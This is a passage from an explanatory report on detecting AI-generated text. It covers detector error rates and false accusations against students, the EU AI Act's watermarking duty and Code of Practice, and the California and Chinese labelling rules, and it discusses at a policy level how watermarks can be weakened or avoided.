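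Updating a hash list has more predictable effects than retraining a classifier. When Facebook listed a variant of the Christchurch video, the new entry affected hardly any uploads except copies of that variant. Retraining a classifier can do more, because the new version may recognise thousands of texts its developers have never seen. But it can also change the result for any human text, including one the previous version cleared.

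Vendors can update classifiers quickly, whereas PhotoDNA's operators can't easily replace its hash function. Pangram retrains its model every three to six weeks, according to Rubyan. An evasion method may therefore stop working within weeks, and a university that keeps its students' essays could scan them again later. But the makers of humanizers can adapt just as quickly, because anyone can pay to submit text to a commercial detector. With PhotoDNA, outsiders needed a leak before they could test pictures freely.

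### False accusations and appeals

Even a low error rate can affect many people. Pangram says that Turnitin advertises a false positive rate of about one in 200, and that its own rate is one in 10,000. If a university's students write 200,000 essays a year without AI, Turnitin's rate would produce 1,000 false flags and Pangram's would produce 20.

Davalos and Yin report in Bloomberg that a teacher told a student named Olmsted that a detector had judged her work likely to be AI-generated, and that a detector had flagged her at least once before. Olmsted denied using AI and stressed to the teacher and a student coordinator that she has autism spectrum disorder. If her usual style set off the detector, the earlier flag was almost no extra evidence against her, though it probably made her look guiltier.

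She had little to refute, because a classifier produces a number without an explanation. Goldbach, who built plagiarism detectors, points out that a plagiarism checker produces a matching source with a date, which both sides can examine at a hearing. Someone reviewing a hash match can likewise look at the picture.

Publishers and readers have relied on detector scores too. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) reports that people credited Pangram with helping to end a lucrative book deal and revealing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Johnston's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that editors also use detectors to screen submissions, and that some rejected writers say the tools were wrong.

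Some of those accused have checked the results themselves. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth quotes James Taranto of the *Journal*, who rescanned three opinion pieces that a paper using Pangram had flagged as AI-generated. One now came back as entirely human, one as 44% AI and one as entirely AI. One of the writers said he used ChatGPT only to check grammar, and another said he didn't use AI at all. By contrast, the blogger Freddie deBoer writes in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that he reproduced a result that labelled part of his own post as 100% AI, although he had used none.

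Conflicting results don't prove the accused innocent. The vendor may have updated the detector between scans, or someone may have submitted a slightly different extract. But a changing score is hard to defend as the basis for a punishment, so anyone who relies on a detector's score should at least record the detector's version, the threshold and the exact text.

The percentages some detectors report are also easy to misread. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test in which Lucky Atamhenwan submitted 81 sample essays to Turnitin. The results suggest Turnitin may overstate minor use of AI and understate heavy use. A university that set penalties by percentage could therefore punish the wrong students most severely.

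An accused student's best evidence is usually a record of how the work was written, such as dated drafts, notes and a document's edit history. The student can also explain the argument in person. It also helps to run the detector on several things the student wrote before ChatGPT existed. If it flags those too, the original flag means little. Because people's writing changes, no flags on the older work would be weaker evidence of guilt than it may seem.

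Academic Jobs reports that Johns Hopkins and Vanderbilt disabled AI detection because it was unreliable. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* advises against using detectors, partly because of bias, inconsistent scores and distrust in the classroom. The University of Kentucky warns teachers that false positives are more likely in writing that leaves little room for individual style, such as definitions and descriptions of standard methods.

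Others use a score only as a reason to ask questions. Mills tells students she will look at what they have shared about their writing process and may ask to meet before giving a grade. Pangram itself advises teachers to start by asking the student. Karr and colleagues would also require evidence from drafts before any punishment. These rules protect honest students better than a stricter threshold would, but they take teachers' time and do nothing about humanized essays that no detector flags.

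Goldbach writes that a university can lose in court when defending an accusation that rests on a score, but he names no case. He would rather universities assess how students develop and defend their work. In November 2026 England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, published research that strengthens his argument. They found that many assessments are unsupervised and that students can use AI to complete them to a high standard with little work of their own, sometimes in minutes.

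## The EU rule on marking AI text

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This includes companies that offer chatbots in the EU.

### What Article 50(2) requires

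The duty to mark AI text falls on the company that puts the system on the market, so a student who hands in a chatbot's essay does not break any EU marking rule. The company's methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The company may consider the type of content, the cost and the state of the art when judging what is feasible. These qualifications are especially important for text because it is harder to mark than images.

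The Act exempts systems that assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. It doesn't define assistance, as Puccetti (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission. He adds that asking a model to improve an essay's style differs from asking it to write the essay, but he knows of no marking method that directly addresses this difference.

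Anthropic marks more text than the Act requires. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) writes that the mark also covers text Claude has only proofread, while a publisher can print an article written entirely by AI without a label. The publisher's exemption comes from Article 50(4), a separate rule on visible labels. Under that rule, anyone who publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The marking of proofread text matters less in practice, because the mark is usually too weak to detect.

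The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) reports that this group included most of the chatbots people used last summer. A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

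### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how much editing a mark must survive or how often a detector may be wrong. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. It is voluntary, and independent experts wrote it with advice from companies, academics and civil society. According to the European Commission, companies that sign the Code can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others must convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholars, describes this advantage as a presumption of compliance. According to the Code, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

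Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs normally need two marks, a watermark and digitally signed metadata. Text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. If someone removes that watermark, there is no second mark to find.

Signatories to the Code must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The final version added this threshold, according to the law firm Freshfields. Many emails, reviews and social media posts are shorter and can go unmarked. The experts expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. But 200 tokens is already ambitious, since OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of psychology passages of that length.

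Companies may add fingerprinting, which the Code's glossary equates with perceptual hashing, or logging, which means keeping a verbatim record of outputs. Neither method is sufficient without a mark. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest fingerprints for pictures and sound and logs for text. One reason for the difference, according to Puccetti, is that identifying features are hard to extract from text.

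A log is the store of past outputs that Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under the Code, users must be able to control what the company logs and how long it keeps the record. This protects someone who asks a chatbot about an illness, but a student who plans to submit an essay written by the chatbot could presumably turn logging off. Puccetti argues that storing every output would also prevent users from exercising their right to erasure under EU data-protection law.

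#### Detection

Signatories must let people check for their marks free of charge. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for large volumes, unless the user is a regulator, journalist, researcher, school or university. Anyone who checks a text can download a signed record containing the time and a hash of the text. In a dispute over an essay, the record would establish exactly which text someone checked and when, though it doesn't have to include the detector's threshold.

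The company must delete each submitted text immediately after checking it and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. This protects students' work but makes it harder to notice an attacker who submits one slightly altered version after another. A replacement detector must still recognise text marked earlier, so the company can't simply discard its old keys.

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make it easier to find the right detector. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, each with its own key. Someone who finds a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors. A joint website could send the post to all of them at once, but their false positives would add up.

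The Code also allows a "signpost", a mark that anyone can read and that identifies which detector to use. Readers would then run only one test, avoiding the extra false positives from running several. But such a mark is also easier to find and copy or remove, and a short text has little room for a second mark.

#### Robustness and removal

Signatories must test their methods against ordinary changes, which for text include replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. They must also test resistance to deliberate removal and to tampering that misrepresents where a text came from. But Bontcheva and colleagues set no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

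The wording of Article 50(2) therefore leaves it unclear whether OpenAI's watermark is robust enough, given that detection falls to 17% when someone replaces a quarter of the words. A regulator could reasonably argue that the state of the art is more robust, because SemField survives much more rewording in laboratory tests. OpenAI could reasonably reply that SemField generates 64 candidates for each sentence it keeps, and that the Act lets providers consider cost.

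The ban on removing marks is narrow. Signatories' terms of service or documentation must forbid users from removing or tampering with metadata, with exceptions for purposes such as security research. This hardly affects chatbot text, which has no metadata. A broader rule bars signatories from offering or promoting tools that circumvent any machine-readable mark, including a watermark, but it doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed.

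A company can still enforce its own contracts. A post published by CREATe discusses what Anthropic could do about Guillaume Meyer, who released the tool said to remove Claude's watermark. Among other things, Anthropic could suspend his account or sue him for breach of contract. The post's author takes the threat seriously but doubts that Anthropic would want the bad publicity of a lawsuit.

#### Who signed

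About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The 95 that signed the section on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list in September. They still have to obey Article 50(2) if they offer generative systems in the EU.

The list also omitted StealthGPT and Undetectable AI, the two humanizers from the classifier tests. The Code is therefore strongest among large companies with reputations to protect, where it is probably needed least.

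### The Commission's study of text marking

The Commission published Puccetti's study in May 2026, while the experts were finishing the Code. Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, wrote it as an independent expert, so it doesn't represent the Commission's official view. He judges marking and detection methods by five criteria:

- Effectiveness is how well a method distinguishes AI text from human text.
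- Robustness is how mature the method is and how much editing it withstands.
- Reliability is how consistently it works across different uses, and how hard it is to forge.
- Accessibility is how easily people can check a text and understand the result.
- Interoperability is whether one check can work for every provider and method.

The table summarises some of Puccetti's ratings. Structural marking changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its output carries a faint signal.

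| Method | AI text detected | Editing needed to weaken detection | Can outsiders learn the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Most | A moderate amount of the words | Partly, with considerable expertise |
| Structural marking | A substantial share | A moderate amount of the words | Yes, from a large set of texts |
| Signed metadata | Nearly all | Any change | No |
| Logging | Most | A significant amount, but less than half | Partly, with considerable expertise |
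| AI-text classifier | A substantial share | A moderate amount of the words | Yes, from a large set of texts |

He concludes that the methods come close to meeting each requirement separately, but that none meets them all. A forger can edit text that carries a robust mark, while a digital signature is easy to remove.

Using both a signature and a watermark doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can remove the signature and then edit the watermarked text. A missing signature wouldn't reveal the attack, since copying text from a PDF into an email also removes the signature.

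This verdict agrees with the experiments on forgery. The individual ratings are less certain, and Puccetti stresses that they are his own and not peer-reviewed. He seems to overestimate the difficulty of learning a watermark when he says it takes considerable expertise, because Jovanović and colleagues automated the process cheaply for green-list watermarks.

He also considers classifiers ineffective outside controlled tests. That judgment is too harsh for the best commercial products on unaltered text, but the Notre Dame results on text run through a humanizer support it. The Code similarly treats classifiers as an optional addition because they were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

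Puccetti argues that no method can meet the interoperability criterion unless providers cooperate. He suggests that a trusted authority run a public website that forwards each text to the participating providers' detectors.

### Who can use the detectors

The Code normally requires a detector that the public can use for any system whose output the public may see. Because detection results for free-form text may be misleading, the Code temporarily lets companies limit access to text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, researchers and educational organisations.

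OpenAI is using a phased approach, starting with researchers. In May 2025, Google began admitting journalists, media professionals and researchers to its SynthID detection portal from a waiting list. On 2 December, Byrne reported for EUobserver that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether the companies' tools had generated a text. Aaronson was disappointed by the lack of public tools but "gratified" that the law had passed.

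Public tools may not work well either. Indicator tested the image and video detection offered by thirteen companies and concluded that the tools needed improvement.

The companies have two good reasons for caution. A public detector can help people forge or remove watermarks, especially if it returns a score. People may also misread the results. Many would take "no watermark found" to mean that a person wrote the text, which Southern (2026) warns against in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. OpenAI also says that views on responsible uses of detection are still developing.

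Ball objects that a company can comply fully while the person who receives a text learns nothing from the mark. She calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". Under Article 50(5), the people concerned must receive the required information clearly and no later than their first exposure to the content. This gives her objection some support, since a detector they can't use hardly meets that requirement.

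Restricting the detector to experts also does not reduce its error rate. An expert may interpret a result more carefully, but the Code's list of experts includes educational organisations, so a teacher could have access to a detector while the student whose work it flags does not. Companies could let anyone accused because of a result submit the disputed text and a few of their older texts. That would take only a handful of queries, far too few to guide a forgery.

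Some critics oppose marking text at all. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) likens the watermark to a badge of shame. That concern is fair when a mark can't show how much of the thinking was the writer's own. The complaint that watermarking makes AI writing worse is weaker. Experts have rejected it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), and Google's test on Gemini users supports them.

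### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026. It requires providers with at least a million users to include hidden marks and offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio, but not for text. A company that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it.

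California's law leaves out text, which is defensible while text watermarks are so easy to remove. Californians avoid misleading results from an official text detector, but the law doesn't help them recognise AI text. OpenAI turns on ChatGPT's text watermark by default only in the EU, so the difference between the EU and California laws affects what a reader can check.

China's labelling rules have been in force since September 2025 and cover text. Providers must put a visible label on AI text and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must look for hidden labels in uploads and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

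The Chinese rules also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or to provide tools for doing so. This is much broader than the ban in the EU Code, which binds users only through a company's terms. But a user can easily delete the visible label, and pasting the text into a new document leaves the metadata label behind.

The ban may discourage companies from openly selling removal tools, but it is hard to enforce against an individual whose copied paragraph shows no trace of ever having had a label. A provider may also supply text without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

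### Open-weight models and rewriting by a second model

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. The duty to mark text applies to providers of complete systems, so a company that offers a chatbot built on an open model has to mark the chatbot's text, while a company that only publishes the model's weights does not. The Code encourages model developers to build in a watermark but does not require it.

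Even if they do, users can often avoid it. The companies' watermarks are added by the program that picks each token, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them with a program that doesn't add a watermark. Puccetti recommends structural marking for open models because the signal is in the weights. But he rates it as less effective than an ordinary watermark and notes that individuals can retrain an open model to change its behaviour, which might weaken the signal too.

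No labelling law is likely to reach someone who runs a model on a laptop that doesn't mark its text. The model only has to be good enough to reword an essay from a better chatbot, not to write one itself.

If a student in the EU has a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT thoroughly reword an essay by Claude, most of Claude's mark disappears, but OpenAI must mark the new version. The teacher could still detect that a machine chose the words by checking with OpenAI. A common system for checking all providers' marks would therefore help against rewriting, though it wouldn't make any single watermark more robust.

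Humanizers are harder to regulate. A humanizer offered in the EU also generates text, so its provider should have to mark the output, which would defeat the product's purpose. The provider might claim the editing exemption by arguing that rewording preserves the customer's meaning. But the exemption seems not to apply, because it covers systems that substantially alter neither the input nor its meaning, and a humanizer replaces much of the input. Enforcement is the larger obstacle, since a small company can sell a humanizer from outside the EU.

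### How the duty differs from hash matching

Platforms use hash matching to check content as users upload it, and the law attaches consequences to what they find. In the United States, a platform that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC. In the EU, the copyright directive can make a large sharing platform liable for its users' infringements.

Article 50(2) applies when content is generated. It doesn't require anyone to run a detector, or require a platform that finds a watermark to label or remove the text. China's rules are closer to hash matching, because platforms there must check uploads and act on the labels they find.

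Most people who share marked text in the EU therefore lose nothing if someone detects the mark, so they have less reason to evade detection than film pirates do. Students, job applicants and freelance writers can lose much more, but it is their universities, employers and editors who impose the consequences.

Article 50 leaves both the consequences and the safeguards to institutions. The copyright directive has a complaints procedure, but Article 50 has no equivalent for people whose text a detector wrongly flags. Such a procedure would be hard to copy for text because a reviewer has no original to compare with a flagged essay unless the provider kept a log.
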